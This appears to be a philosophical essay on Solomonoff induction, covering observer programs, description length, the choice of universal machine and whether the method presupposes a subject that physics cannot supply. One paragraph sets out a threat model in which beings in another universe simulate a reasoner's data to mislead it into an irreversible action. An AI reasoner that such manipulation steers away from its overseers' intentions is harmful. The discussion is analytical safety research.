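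In Christiano's argument about thick computers, the moral weight of a simulated person depends on how the person is specified. Suppose a computer two atoms thick runs a simulated person, and someone splits it into two computers, each one atom thick. Christiano wants to avoid the conclusion that the split creates a second person of moral importance. He argues that each layer of atoms already had its own description before the split, so the total weight stays the same. But then a simulated person should pay to move to a thicker computer, even though they wouldn't feel any difference. Carlsmith asks why the shortest program would point to layers of atoms and not to computers. A program could also find the computer once and follow it from then on, in which case losing a layer would hardly change the program's length.

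One could admit ignorance and treat the ten people in the rooms as equally likely. Carlsmith thinks this is the best available response, but it gives up one of the theory's main attractions, a way to share out probability among infinitely many people. He sees a quick calculation about a medical test as a simplified version of what an ideal reasoner would do, whereas with UDASSA he feels he is only guessing at what that reasoner would conclude. His worry seems fair for small differences in length, but less convincing for the pedestal and the library, where the shelf number alone could take thousands of bits.

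### The philosopher and the two doors

*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* leaves unanswered what the method implies about the argument that we live in a simulation. Leuenberger (2021), in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, uses description length to answer a similar question. In its thought experiment, a scientist scans a penniless philosopher's brain and simulates him and the room he is in. The original and the copy talk by video until both admit they can't tell which one is the original. The room has a red door and a blue door. If they leave by the red door, the original gets a large reward but the copy is tortured to death. If they leave by the blue door, the original stays poor and the copy ends painlessly. If the philosopher is equally likely to be the original or the copy, the reward isn't worth the risk.

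Leuenberger divides the shortest program for the philosopher's experience into four parts. The first generates the history of the universe, the second finds the right mind in it, the third works out from the physical events what that mind is computing, and the fourth derives the structure of the experience from those computations. This structure includes only what one could in principle describe, such as which colours look similar, and leaves out the redness of red. The first and last parts are practically the same for the original and the copy. Leuenberger expects little difference in the second part, because the number of bits needed to find the mind grows only with the logarithm of the number of minds.

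Leuenberger expects the third part to decide whether the philosopher is the original or the copy. In a brain, a program that has identified moving electric charges is already close to describing what the neurons are doing. In a computer, it still has to interpret binary currents, through layers of software, as the shapes and voltages of simulated neurons. If this makes the program for the copy δ bits longer, the odds that the philosopher is the original are 2^δ to 1. A 20-bit difference gives odds of about a million to one. Software usually takes far more than 20 bits to describe, so Leuenberger has the philosopher leave by the red door.

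The software's length does not count towards the third part, however, because the world program already generates the simulator, along with the people who wrote it. The third part only has to specify how the simulator stores its results. If the simulator keeps every neuron's voltage in a numbered table, reading the table might take fewer bits than picking out neurons from the surrounding tissue, which could favour the copy. Leuenberger accepts that the decision would be harder if the copy ran on specialised brain-like hardware without complex software, but ordinary software may cause the same difficulty.

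The number of copies could also matter. If someone ran a million simulations, each with an address as long as the original's, their combined weight would cancel a 20-bit difference. Whatever the odds, the copy reasons as the original does, so it also chooses the red door. Like the sleeper in room 2, it follows a rule that is certain to fail in its case.

Leuenberger then treats a mind's weight as its quantity of consciousness, and concludes that a realistic digital emulation of a brain would be orders of magnitude less conscious than the brain itself. This could affect whether to upload one's mind and whether it is wrong to exploit digital workers. To support the link between weight and consciousness, he says that if there are 1,000 people at place A and ten at place B, you are probably at A, which also contains 100 times as much consciousness. But this example counts every person equally,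 so it gives no reason to think that a person with a longer description is less conscious. The conclusion is far too weakly supported to justify mistreating anyone.

### Universes that output our data on purpose

Kosoy and Appel worry about a problem of deception that Christiano articulated, in which beings in another universe simulate a reasoner's surroundings to mislead it. The danger arises when the observer program is long. As Kosoy explained to Filan, the beings could write the reasoner's observations somewhere easy to describe, such as in their equivalent of electron spins, so that a program could read them without a long description of a camera. Their first false prediction would expose them, but by then the reasoner may have done something irreversible. Kosoy's main reply is to do without the observer program. She and Appel instead have an agent search the world for its own code,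 so an easily read output has no special advantage. She conjectures that such agents would come to agree with others in the same universe about whether it is a simulation, but she has not proved it. Someone who keeps the observer program can reply that it must also specify where to find the right output from the simulators. If reading the spins takes 100 fewer bits but the simulators write 2^100 different streams in equally accessible places, selecting ours takes 100 bits and cancels the advantage. This reply does not address simulators who care about only a few reasoners, and nobody knows how much weight they should have.

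### A calculation that would help

Much of this disagreement is about the lengths of programs that nobody has written. Conway's Game of Life would be a good place to start writing them. It is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Its rule fits in an 18-bit table, yet patterns in the grid can carry out any computation. Someone could build a sensor in the grid, connect it to a computer, and write the shortest program they could find for reading the sensor's log. They could then simulate the same sensor on a computer elsewhere in the grid and write a program to read the simulated sensor's log.

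Each program's length would be only an upper limit on the shortest possible length, because there is no general way to prove that a program is the shortest. The readout would almost certainly be longer than the 18-bit rule, as Kosoy expects, but this would reflect the shortness of the rule more than the difficulty of reading a sensor. The differences between programs would be more informative. Comparing numbered addresses with coordinates would show when copies start to add weight, and comparing the two logs would test Leuenberger's claim that originals are easier to read than simulations. If small changes to the simulator reversed the result of that test, his philosopher would have no good reason to choose the red door.

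## Whose language measures simplicity

The 18 bits for the Game of Life's rule and Hutter's 111 bits for an address are lengths on a universal machine that someone has to choose. This choice can matter a lot for the observer program, because the amounts in dispute are often smaller than the differences in length between machines, though defenders of Solomonoff induction usually say that the choice makes little difference.

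### Translating between machines

Let U and V be two universal machines. V can imitate any machine, so some program t makes it imitate U. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) writes this as V(tp) = U(p). In other words, if we put the translator t in front of any program p written for U, V prints what U would have printed. If t is c bits long, it follows that

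K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c,

where K_U(x) and K_V(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs for x on the two machines. A translator in the other direction gives the same inequality with U and V exchanged. The two lengths therefore never differ by more than the length of the longer translator. This is the invariance theorem. The constant depends only on the two machines and not on x, as *Occam's Razor as a Formal Basis for a Physical Theory* notes, so it is the same for ten symbols as for a lifetime of observations.

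Sterkenburg points out that the importance of the constant depends on what we fix first. For two fixed machines, the difference per symbol shrinks to zero as the string grows. But if we fix the string and then look for machines, the difference "can be literally anything". People trying to explain observations they already have are in this second situation, because their string is already fixed.

### A machine with "my sensor" built in

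Suppose two hypotheses predict the same observations forever and share a readout part, which we can leave out of the sums. The cosmic hypothesis has 16,000 bits of laws, which was Hutter's guess, and a locating part of 111 bits. The egocentric hypothesis describes a world arranged around the observer, so it needs no locating part, but suppose that writing the laws from the observer's position takes 60 extra bits.

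We can make a machine V by adding an instruction called "my sensor" to U. The instruction supplies the observer's address and takes 3 bits. Every program for V also begins with one bit that turns the instruction on or off.

| | Machine U | Machine V |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmic hypothesis | 16,000 + 111 = 16,111 bits | 1 + 16,000 + 3 = 16,004 bits |
| Egocentric hypothesis | 16,060 bits | 1 + 16,060 = 16,061 bits |
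| Shorter hypothesis | egocentric, by 51 bits | cosmic, by 57 bits |

The egocentric hypothesis has about 2 × 10^15 times as much weight as the cosmic one on U, but only about 10^-17 times as much on V.

This is consistent with the invariance theorem. A translator that lets U run V's programs has to contain the 111-bit address and a definition of the new instruction. If the definition takes 89 bits, the translator is 200 bits long, and the cosmic hypothesis is only 107 bits shorter on V. The theorem therefore allows a change of up to 200 bits, which is enough to reverse any lead that depends on a 111-bit address. Another machine, with coordinates that start at the observer, would shorten the egocentric laws and put the egocentric hypothesis ahead again.

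"My sensor" stands for one fixed address built into V, so it is not an indexical despite its name. If a reasoner's data came from a different sensor, programs that used the instruction would soon fail to predict the data, and the reasoner would fall back on programs that are one bit longer than on U. Building in an address therefore saves 107 bits if the address is right and does little harm if it is wrong. But to build in the right address on purpose, the designer must already know where the reasoner is, which is what the locating part was supposed to specify.

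### What more data can settle

Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the choice of machine matters only for short strings. For any short string and any finite continuation, there is a machine that predicts that continuation, but this freedom disappears as the string grows. They also suggest putting prior knowledge, up to all of science, in front of the data so that the string is never short. This is a good reply for forecasts, because a 200-bit translator raises the limit on the total squared error over an endless stream by only about 69.

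Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers a string that begins with ten zeros. On a "natural" machine, the program for zeros forever is shorter than the program for ten zeros followed by ones. On a "gruesome" machine it is longer, so the next digit is predicted to be more likely a one than a zero. The name comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald observed so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Convergence implies that users of the two machines will almost surely agree eventually, but it gives neither of them a reason to expect the next emerald to be green.

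More data doesn't help with the egocentric and cosmic hypotheses, because they always make the same forecasts. Users of U and V could agree about every future observation and still disagree about which world they live in. Putting all of science in front of the data doesn't help either, because both hypotheses must print that too. With sensors 613 and 614, the choice of machine does affect one forecast, for the step at which their readings first differ, but their shared past cannot correct it. Convergence therefore cannot determine an objective length for the observer program.

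### What the preference for short programs assumes

The convergence theorem may at least justify penalizing length, whichever machine we use. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) reconstructs the argument that many writers on the subject suggest. According to this argument, Solomonoff's predictors prefer continuations that make the data more compressible, and they are reliable in essentially every case, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

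"Essentially every case" means every case in which the source of the data is effective. In Sterkenburg's usage, a source is effective if a computation can approach its probabilities from below. He then uses a 2013 theorem of Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, which states that the predictors one can get by feeding coin tosses to universal machines are exactly those one can get by mixing all effective sources, with any effective choice of positive weights. Choosing a machine is therefore the same as choosing a prior, and all these predictors share the assumption that the source is effective.

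Put this way, the argument shows only that predictors that assume an effective source are reliable if the source is effective. In Sterkenburg's words, "We got out what we put in, after all." This supports the doubt he raises in *Solomonoff Induction* about whether the preference for short programs is needed.

Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, argues that physics supports the assumption of an effective source, since any system of finite size and energy has finite entropy, which he takes to imply computable probabilities. That inference seems wrong, because a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number has at most one bit of entropy per toss, yet no program can calculate its probabilities to any desired precision. Even a successful defence of the assumption would not settle how many bits an address takes. The egocentric and cosmic hypotheses are both computable, so both have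 positive weight on every universal machine, which is all the theorem requires.

Sterkenburg quotes Solomonoff as saying that he had long regarded the choice of machine as "a serious flaw" and looked for an objective machine. Solomonoff later came to welcome the choice as a way to put in prior knowledge. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also acknowledges that its use of the universal prior replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine.

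### Two replies that do not combine

The universal prior depends on the choice of universal machine, and defenders reply that all universal priors converge. It is also uncomputable, and they reply that computable approximations exist. Anyone who wants to use the prior therefore needs an approximation, but the approximations need not converge, and Neth argues that this undermines the first reply.

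Universal priors converge because each gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that any other gives it, so none rules out anything that another allows. By Putnam's diagonal argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may therefore rule out different sequences, and then they may never agree. Neth cites a 2018 theorem of Nielsen and Stewart that if one prior allows something another rules out, the first must give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as both are updated on the same data.

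A simple case, adapted from one of Neth's, shows how this happens. Ada treats a stream as tosses of a fair coin. Ben gives a probability of one half to the fair coin and one half to "zeros forever". After ten zeros, Ben is 99.9% confident of zeros forever, while Ada still gives that hypothesis no probability and forecasts the next symbol at even odds. Her forecast stays the same however many more zeros appear, while Ben grows more confident.

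One response is to accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. Their users would then share an assumption stronger than computability, and the universal prior was meant to avoid such assumptions. Another response is to treat the approximations as calculating aids and the uncomputable prior as the reasoner's real beliefs. Neth doubts that a physical reasoner could have such beliefs, since it seems able to represent and act on only a computable prior.

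People who want only an ideal standard can avoid the dilemma by keeping convergence and doing without approximations. But they can't use convergence to determine how many bits an address should take.

### Turning any prior into a code

If the set of hypotheses is finite, one can take almost any opinion about which are likely and construct a language in which that opinion follows Occam's razor. Michael Timothy Bennett, a critic of simplicity as a standard for intelligence, makes this point in *The Wrong Razor* (2026). An Occam prior gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^-L, where L is the length of its code word. Bennett shows that any prior that gives every hypothesis a positive probability is within a factor of two of an Occam prior for some prefix-free code.

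The proof takes a few lines. For a hypothesis with probability p, let L be −log2 p rounded up to a whole number. Rounding up adds less than 1, so

p/2 < 2^-L ≤ p.

The probabilities add up to 1, so the weights 2^-L add up to at most 1. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) states the converse of Kraft's inequality, that a prefix-free code with given lengths exists whenever those weights add up to at most 1. The hypotheses therefore have a code with exactly these lengths. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give lengths of 1, 2 and 4 bits, and the code words could be 0, 10 and 1100. The weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.0625, each more than half the original probability.

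Suppose someone gives the egocentric hypothesis a probability of 0.99 and the cosmic one 0.01. A code based on these probabilities gives them code words of 1 and 7 bits. Someone with the opposite opinion gets the same lengths swapped, and each can claim to prefer the simpler hypothesis. A universal machine could include either code as a look-up table and run all other programs after a longer prefix.

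So calling the cosmic hypothesis simpler adds nothing to calling it more probable unless the speaker can defend the code on other grounds. Sometimes this is possible, as when physicists use short names for quantities that have proved useful in many problems. A code invented to fit one person's opinion about two hypotheses has no such record. Bennett's result shows that every prior has a code that fits it, but it doesn't show that all codes are equally reasonable.

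Bennett wants to replace the shortest correct description with the weakest, as Bennett (2023) had already proposed. Roughly, a description is weaker if it is compatible with more of the further requirements an agent might have to meet. Suppose there are ten possible further requirements, and one policy is compatible with eight of them and another with three. If one of the ten then arrives at random, the first policy has an 80% chance of meeting it and the second has a 30% chance. Renaming or re-encoding the policies doesn't change these numbers. Bennett shows that the weakest correct choice is optimal if the unseen requirements are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them doesn't change their joint probability.

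This avoids dependence on a code, but someone still has to decide what counts as one possible requirement. If we split one of the three requirements that suit the other policy into a hundred variants, that policy becomes the weaker one. Bennett ties the possibilities to the agent's body and situation, which is less arbitrary than choosing a programming language, but the argument still depends heavily on the assumption that the possibilities are exchangeable. Weakness also seems unable to penalize a hypothesis for the complexity of its observer program. If the requirements concern only observations, the egocentric and cosmic hypotheses are compatible with exactly the same ones and are therefore equally weak.

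### The universe as the machine

Özkural proposes using physics to choose the machine. Every stored bit takes up space, so he measures the complexity of a message by the volume of the smallest physical machine that can emit it. A machine of volume V gets a prior weight proportional to e^(−λV), where λ is a constant.

Özkural is answering an objection by the philosopher Panu Raatikainen, who constructed strange reference machines by reordering the list of programs. Özkural argues that specifying a reordering takes information, so a physical machine that contained it would need more room. The same reply works well against the built-in sensor, because a 111-bit address adds to the machine's volume wherever a designer stores it.

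The proposal has other arbitrary choices, though. Özkural thinks 1 would be an unbiased value for λ but that a smaller one may be better for physical reasons. If one machine is 10 units larger than another, the smaller machine gets about 22,000 times as much weight when λ is 1, but only 2.7 times as much when λ is 0.1. He also lists six alternative measures based on energy and on action, which is energy multiplied by time. These may rank machines differently from volume.

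Volume also seems to penalise world programs for the memory they need to run. A program of 16,000 bits fits in a small memory, but a machine that runs it from the big bang also needs room for the state of the simulated universe. A device that stores the observations as a list would be far smaller. If working memory counts, as it appears to in a measure of the whole machine, the cosmic hypothesis could score worse than the list however simple its laws were.

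Özkural acknowledges that the universe is the lowest-level computer one could choose and that nobody yet has a complete description of how it computes. For everyday problems, he would therefore put prior knowledge in a separate memory bank and measure only what the machine needs beyond it. If the memory bank may contain the observer's address, the address again adds nothing to the measured complexity. Measuring theories of physics by the sizes of machines in our universe is also somewhat circular, since we need a theory of physics to know how large those machines must be.

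### Natural machines and average addresses

In 2009, Hutter listed identifying "natural" universal machines as an open problem. Rathmanner and Hutter observe that defining a natural way of encoding things is the same problem, though it might seem easier to agree on one. In 2010, Müller tried to construct a version of algorithmic probability that did not depend on the machine. Sterkenburg quotes his conclusion that "There is no way to get completely rid of machine-dependence". In his later theory, Müller counts only results that hold on every machine as predictions.

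*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a partial answer to Hutter's problem. Mixing a universal prior with another prior from a very general class produces a new universal prior, so universality alone rules out almost no opinions. If some class of machines is especially good for induction, it must therefore restrict the weights its members can assign. A definition of "natural" would have to impose such a restriction, but this result doesn't provide the definition.

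A more modest solution is to agree on a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) recommends a "Schelling point", a choice that people can settle on because it stands out. Individuals could still use their own languages and background knowledge, but they would list these separately as information added to the common machine. In the earlier example, the 200-bit translator would appear on that list, so nobody could hide the address it contains in their choice of language. This doesn't settle whether an observer's address should count against a hypothesis or belong to the background knowledge.

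Any machine can give short addresses to only a small fraction of observers. By Kraft's inequality, at most 128 of the 1,024 sensors can have addresses of 7 bits or fewer in any prefix-free code, and the average length over all of them is at least 10 bits. If an index has 2^111 possible values, their addresses average at least 111 bits on every machine, and at most about one value in a million can have an address of 91 bits or fewer.

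We can therefore defend Hutter's figure as a minimum average over all the places his index covers. It need not apply to any particular observer, since a machine can give a short address to any one sensor. We can reject such a machine on the grounds that no place deserves special treatment before we have any data. That seems reasonable, but it is a principle of indifference between places, and we would have to adopt it before measuring any program's length.

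## Whether the method presupposes a subject that physics cannot supply

Suppose everyone agreed on a universal machine and on how to spread weight over places. That would settle how many bits it takes to specify sensor 613. It would not settle why a hypothesis has to match the log of sensor 613 and not some other log. This gap is the basis for an argument that Solomonoff induction takes a subject for granted:

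1. The data are a single observation stream.
2. The world program generates a universe containing many possible streams, and it does not specify which of them is the data.
3. The observer program does specify one, but only by a number, coordinates or a description that anyone could use.
4. That address counts as correct only because the program's output matches a stream the reasoner already has.
5. So something fixed whose stream it was before the reasoner considered any hypothesis.

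The argument depends mostly on step 4. A reasoner at sensor 613 discards the program for sensor 20 even though that program contains no error about the universe. The universal prior can't explain why, since reasoners at both sensors start with the same one. "Before" in step 5 therefore refers to the order of explanation. Which symbols will count is already settled, though the symbols themselves may arrive later.

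### Three meanings of "presuppose"

On an epistemic reading, the conclusion is that the method needs data, just as fitting a line requires a set of points. This follows from steps 1 and 4, and nobody disputes it.

On a semantic reading, the method needs a way to refer to these data. Steps 3 and 5 support this, because the updating rule is "discard every program that disagrees with these data". Replacing "these data" with "the log of sensor 613" gives a different rule, which a reasoner who doesn't know its sensor's number can't follow, though it can follow the original. A reasoner at sensor 613 who believes it is at sensor 614 will look for the wrong log if it tries to identify its data by sensor number. But this concerns how someone has to state or understand the rule. A machine can carry out the rule by comparing two voltages, without referring to either.

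The ambitious, ontological reading holds that subjects are among the basic things in the world, so a complete physics would leave something out. None of the five steps supports this, because they all remain true if the "reasoner" is a circuit in an empty building that checks a thermometer's signal against a bank of programs, and physics can describe that circuit completely. The ontological conclusion requires the further premise that anything that only an indexical can express is an additional fact about the world.

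### What the wire explains

Physicalists can accept all five steps and say that a piece of wire does what step 5 describes. Suppose predictor A receives its signal from sensor 613 and predictor B from sensor 20. An engineer can explain why A keeps the program with 613 in it without using indexicals or referring to a subject. The sensor's signal travels down the wire, and a comparator checks each symbol against the output of each program and switches off any program that doesn't match. If the engineer had swapped the wires before the first symbol, A would have kept the program for sensor 20.

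That leaves the earlier objection that a reasoner who reads the engineer's diagram still has to recognise A as itself. A physicalist can describe that recognition as another physical event. The reasoner could pull out a plug and see which wire in the diagram goes dead, which is a version of Taylor's test. Alternatively, its designer could give it its source code, as Kosoy proposes. Afterwards it would treat damage to A as damage to itself, much as Perry stopped to fix his own sack.

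The objection is harder to answer when there is nothing to test. Suppose sensors 613 and 614, with their identical pasts, each feed a predictor of the same design. A reasoner that has the complete diagram, including both sensors' next symbols, still can't tell which predictor it is. The physicalist replies that nothing is missing from the diagram. The right answer to "which one am I?" is "the one at 613" for the predictor at 613 and "the one at 614" for its twin. The diagram contains both predictors, but neither is yet in a state that depends on the difference between them. This seems to me a good answer to the ontological reading, but it does not address the semantic one, since the twins lack knowledge that no addition to the diagram would give them.

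One participant in a discussion with Taylor tried to remove the semantic problem as well by treating reference as a kind of communication. On this account, which draws on the philosophers W. V. Quine and Paul Grice, people point at things by predicting what an audience will take them to be pointing at. Taylor replied that whether an act of communication is useful also depends on a standpoint. The proposal is plausible for two shoppers in a supermarket, but a lone predictor has no audience, so it doesn't help much here. The wiring reply doesn't depend on it, since a predictor can receive its data without referring to them.

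### Creatures in the Game of Life

One can imagine an outsider explaining a whole society inside Conway's Game of Life, the grid of cells with an 18-bit rule, the way the engineer explains predictor A. Large patterns in the grid can work as self-reproducing computers, and the computer scientist John McCarthy considered programming them to be physicists in their own world in *Gedanken Experiments with Life World Physicists* (1983).

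In reply to Taylor's puzzles for physicalists, a critic imagines intelligent creatures of this kind evolving in the grid. They talk, refer to things, examine their own thoughts and make decisions, and an outside observer can trace the mechanism behind all of it. Some of the more introspective ones then develop a theory that their experience requires indexicals, free will or qualia to be fundamental. The observer can tell that they are confused, because the rule for the cells accounts for everything they do, including believing the theory. The critic asks why we should think we are different, but admits that the argument is not tight.

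Taylor replies that the simulation supplies only a grid of cells that are on or off at each step, so the observer has to work out which patterns are agents and which of their activities are references. To do this, the observer relies on concepts such as "reference" that people learned by using them, without any definition in terms of cells. Taylor also says that she is special compared with the creatures, but only in the "tautological way" that she is here and now and they are not. The creatures could say the same about themselves. She wants both sides to build a joint account in which nobody counts as special unless there is some important asymmetry.

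That is a large concession, because if the joint account gives nobody a special place, indexicals belong to how each party arrives at the account and not to the world it describes. Taylor is still right that we need the idea of a reference before we can find one in the grid, but this doesn't show that references are basic constituents of the world. We also need the idea of a clock before we can find one in a heap of brass parts, and that doesn't make clocks basic.

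Another critic made a similar complaint about the word "fundamental". Indexicals might be fundamental to how we know or refer to things without being fundamental to what exists. Taylor answered that "fundamental entity" is itself a reference, and that all references depend on a standpoint. The critic replied that she had not shown this for references to classes of things. Even if she had, it wouldn't follow that indexicals are fundamental to what exists. Anyone who photographs a mountain has to stand somewhere, but the mountain's height doesn't depend on where they stand.

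Taylor also distrusts the outside observer. Someone suggested to her that we can imagine an outside view of our world by thinking of a video game, whose players see things the characters cannot. She pointed out that the camera in *Super Mario Bros.* follows Mario around, and that in *Mario Kart* each player gets a separate screen. An outside view is still a view from somewhere, and we have to place it relative to the people in the scene. The engineer who inspects predictors A and B also has a standpoint, but an engineer on the other side of the room would draw the same wiring diagram.

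### Code that selects whose view appears

The critic assumes that the rule and the cells are all there is to the creatures' world. Conitzer (2018), in *A Puzzle about Further Facts*, describes someone who correctly rejects the corresponding assumption about a simulated world. In a computer lab, Fonda sees a monitor showing that world from the viewpoint of an agent called Alpha. She works out the world's physics, then realises that the computer must also be running code that displays Alpha's view. A programmer could change this code to show another agent's view, or to swap red and blue, without changing the simulated physics. Fonda concludes that there are "further facts", facts that the simulated world's laws and starting conditions do not determine.

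Her extra code is effectively an observer program, and Conitzer's next two cases test how much she can infer from it. In the first, Fonda wears a virtual-reality headset for so long that she forgets everything outside the simulation, including who she is. She reasons as before that some further fact must explain why this view appears to her. In the second, she walks outdoors and has the same thought about the real world.

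If the thought is unjustified outdoors, it must stop being justified at some point along the way. Conitzer thinks the physicalist's best option is to say that this happens between the monitor and the headset. Once Fonda has forgotten the lab, she might be Alpha for all she knows, so it makes no sense to ask why Alpha's view, rather than somebody else's, appears to her. But her conclusion is still true, because the display code is still running. The physicalist can say only that she has no good reason to believe it. Conitzer infers that, if our evidence is like hers, we can't be certain that the physical facts fix all the facts about experience.

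Solomonoff induction resembles the case with the monitor. The universal machine simulates a universe and prints one stream from it for a reasoner outside. For that reasoner, the observer program specifies something the simulated physics leaves open. But if the reasoner is inside the universe, the wire from its sensor is already part of the physics. The need for an observer program is therefore evidence of facts beyond physics only if we already assume that the reasoner is outside the universe, as the standard form of the method does.

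Conitzer warns against defending physicalism by expanding "physics" to cover whatever lies outside it. One could use the same move to count souls that watch the world from elsewhere as physical. The wiring reply avoids this move, because the wire obeys the same laws as the sensor.

### List's argument from first-personal facts

The philosopher Christian List offers a reason to count indexical facts as facts about the world, which the five steps lacked. List (2023), in *The first-personal argument against physicalism*, defines physicalism as the thesis that all facts supervene on the physical ones. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first could not be different unless the second were different too. List borrows an example from Lewis, a picture made of printed dots, in which the shapes cannot change unless some of the dots do. His argument has three premises:

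- Some facts about subjective experience are first-personal and indexical.
- Physical facts, as people usually understand them, are third-personal and non-indexical.
- First-personal and indexical facts do not supervene on third-personal and non-indexical ones.

Together they imply that some facts about experience don't supervene on the physical facts, so physicalism is false.

Better-known arguments against physicalism rely on what people can learn or conceive. In the most famous, by Frank Jackson, a scientist knows all the physics of colour vision but has only ever seen black and white. She seems to learn something when she first sees a ripe tomato. Physicalists can answer that physics may determine a fact even if nobody can deduce it from the physics. That answer doesn't affect List's argument, which concerns the facts themselves rather than what anyone could deduce.

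The third premise is the easiest to defend. Lewis's two gods know every non-indexical fact, and those facts are the same whichever god one is. List represents a third-personal fact by a set of possible worlds and a first-personal fact by a set of "centred worlds", each consisting of a world and a centre in it. Two centred worlds can contain the same world but have different centres, like the programs for two sensors in the toy universe.

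List supports the second premise with the history of science, which has moved towards descriptions that depend less on anyone's viewpoint. He cites Robert Nozick's theory that objective facts are those that stay the same under admissible changes of viewpoint. The engineers' wiring diagram passes that test, although each engineer sees the wires from a particular position. List acknowledges a few possible exceptions in physics, such as QBism, an interpretation of quantum theory that puts the observer at the centre, but he doesn't consider them mainstream.

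Physicalists' best reply is to reject the first premise by denying that any facts are first-personal. On this view, when List says "I am seeing a bright red tomato", he states the same fact that someone else would state by saying "Christian is seeing a bright red tomato", and the two speakers only present it differently. List answers that this leaves out something real. He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who concedes that an indexical may not be an objective fact about the world but insists that "it is the world as I find it that needs explanation".

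I think the physicalist has the stronger case here, at least for Solomonoff induction. List says that his argument also works if its premises mention only indexicality, but indexical facts are very common. Any universe with two thermometers has a fact of the form "this thermometer reads 21 degrees" that the complete list of readings doesn't settle, and few physicalists meant to deny that. List can point instead to richer facts about what an experience is like for the person who has it. Those would be a serious problem for physicalism, but the five steps don't support them, because the method's data are symbols that an unattended sensor could produce. Chalmers himself calls the indexical fact "thin" compared with the facts about consciousness.

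The argument also applies to dualism. Dualists add mental properties to the physical description of the world, but List thinks the fuller description is still third-personal. It can record that one person has a pain in the right arm and another has a pain in the left, without recording which of them is me. The philosopher Benj Hellie calls the question of why I am one of them and not the other the "vertiginous question". List grants that it may have no answer, and asks only that a theory leave room for a brute fact about which one I am. A physicalist may reasonably suspect a demand that no third-personal description could meet, since a failure shared by all such descriptions is probably due to the nature of description itself.

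### Does the method lead to solipsism?

Accepting first-personal facts has a price. List (2024), in *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness*, argues that a theory of consciousness cannot keep all four of the following claims, although any three are consistent:

- First-personal facts are real.
- Other conscious subjects exist.
- The facts form a coherent whole.
- There is only one world.

Suppose it is a fact about the world that this is sensor 613, but a second subject can say with equal justification that this is sensor 20. A single coherent world can't contain both facts. One can divide the facts into separate sets, give each subject a separate world, or deny that there is a second subject. List takes the second option in his "many-worlds theory of consciousness". A physicalist instead denies that "this is sensor 613" states a fact about the world beyond the physical facts, such as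 how the sensors are wired.

*Solomonoff's solipsism*, a short online post, claims that Solomonoff induction leads directly to solipsism, the denial that there is a second subject. According to the post, the method gives zero probability to solipsism being false, because all the weight goes to world models that are one-dimensional sequences, in which each state has exactly one successor and there is no room for anybody else.

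Commenters point out that the post confuses the predicted sequence with the model that predicts it. A model can contain the laws of a universe, 13.7 billion years of its history, and an observer whose sensors have particular properties, yet it might predict only that the next symbol is a 0 with probability 0.9. A model may also describe an eternal universe with simple laws and still predict that the stream of symbols will soon end, because the camera that produces it is about to fail.

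The post's author later limited the claim to deterministic computers. One reply explains that this makes no difference, because deterministic and nondeterministic Turing machines compute the same functions. The result depends on the lengths of the competing programs. In the toy universe, the stored list of sensor 613's readings eventually grows longer than the program that simulates all the sensors. From then on, the hypothesis that includes 1,023 other streams has more weight than the one with a single stream.

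The author's better point was that the larger reality is an addition to Solomonoff induction. The forecasts depend only on what a program prints. Whether the other 1,023 sensors in its working memory stand for anything real is a matter of interpretation. Someone could use the simulating program for every forecast and regard the rest of its universe as a calculating aid, as Müller does with the computation behind an observer's experience. So the method doesn't imply solipsism, and it can't refute a solipsist who is willing to use the same programs as everyone else. Most of us would still take a program's success as some reason to believe in the world it simulates, but that is an extra step, which we also take with any scientific theory.

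### What each side would have to show

To show that physics cannot supply the subject, an opponent of physicalism needs two situations that share all their physical facts, including the wiring, but differ in whose data they are. Our ability to say "I could have been the one at sensor 20" is not enough, because the Game of Life creatures would say it too, and the rule for their cells would explain why. Conitzer's lab provides such a pair if we count only the simulated physics, but the difference comes from a display outside the simulation. The opponent would have to give a reason to believe that our own world has a counterpart of that display. They could instead argue from experience itself, but that argument would not depend on Solomonoff induction.

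The semantic conclusion requires much less. Its supporters need to show only that no reasoner could adopt the updating rule as its own without some equivalent of "these data". The example of the reasoner who is mistaken about its sensor's number gives good reason to think so.

Physicalists still have to define a data stream in physical terms. In the Game of Life, they would need a test, stated in terms of cells, for what counts as a predictor and which signals are its input. If the test also accepted most random blocks of cells, the person applying it would be choosing the streams, and Taylor could fairly say that the observer had supplied what the physics lacked. That complaint would be much weaker if the test picked out only patterns that compare signals with predictions and change as a result. The physicalists would then have to use the rule for the cells to explain why a creature with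 a complete map of its grid can still ask which pattern it is. The twin predictors suggest a possible explanation, since neither one's state depends on its position and further study of the map will not change that.
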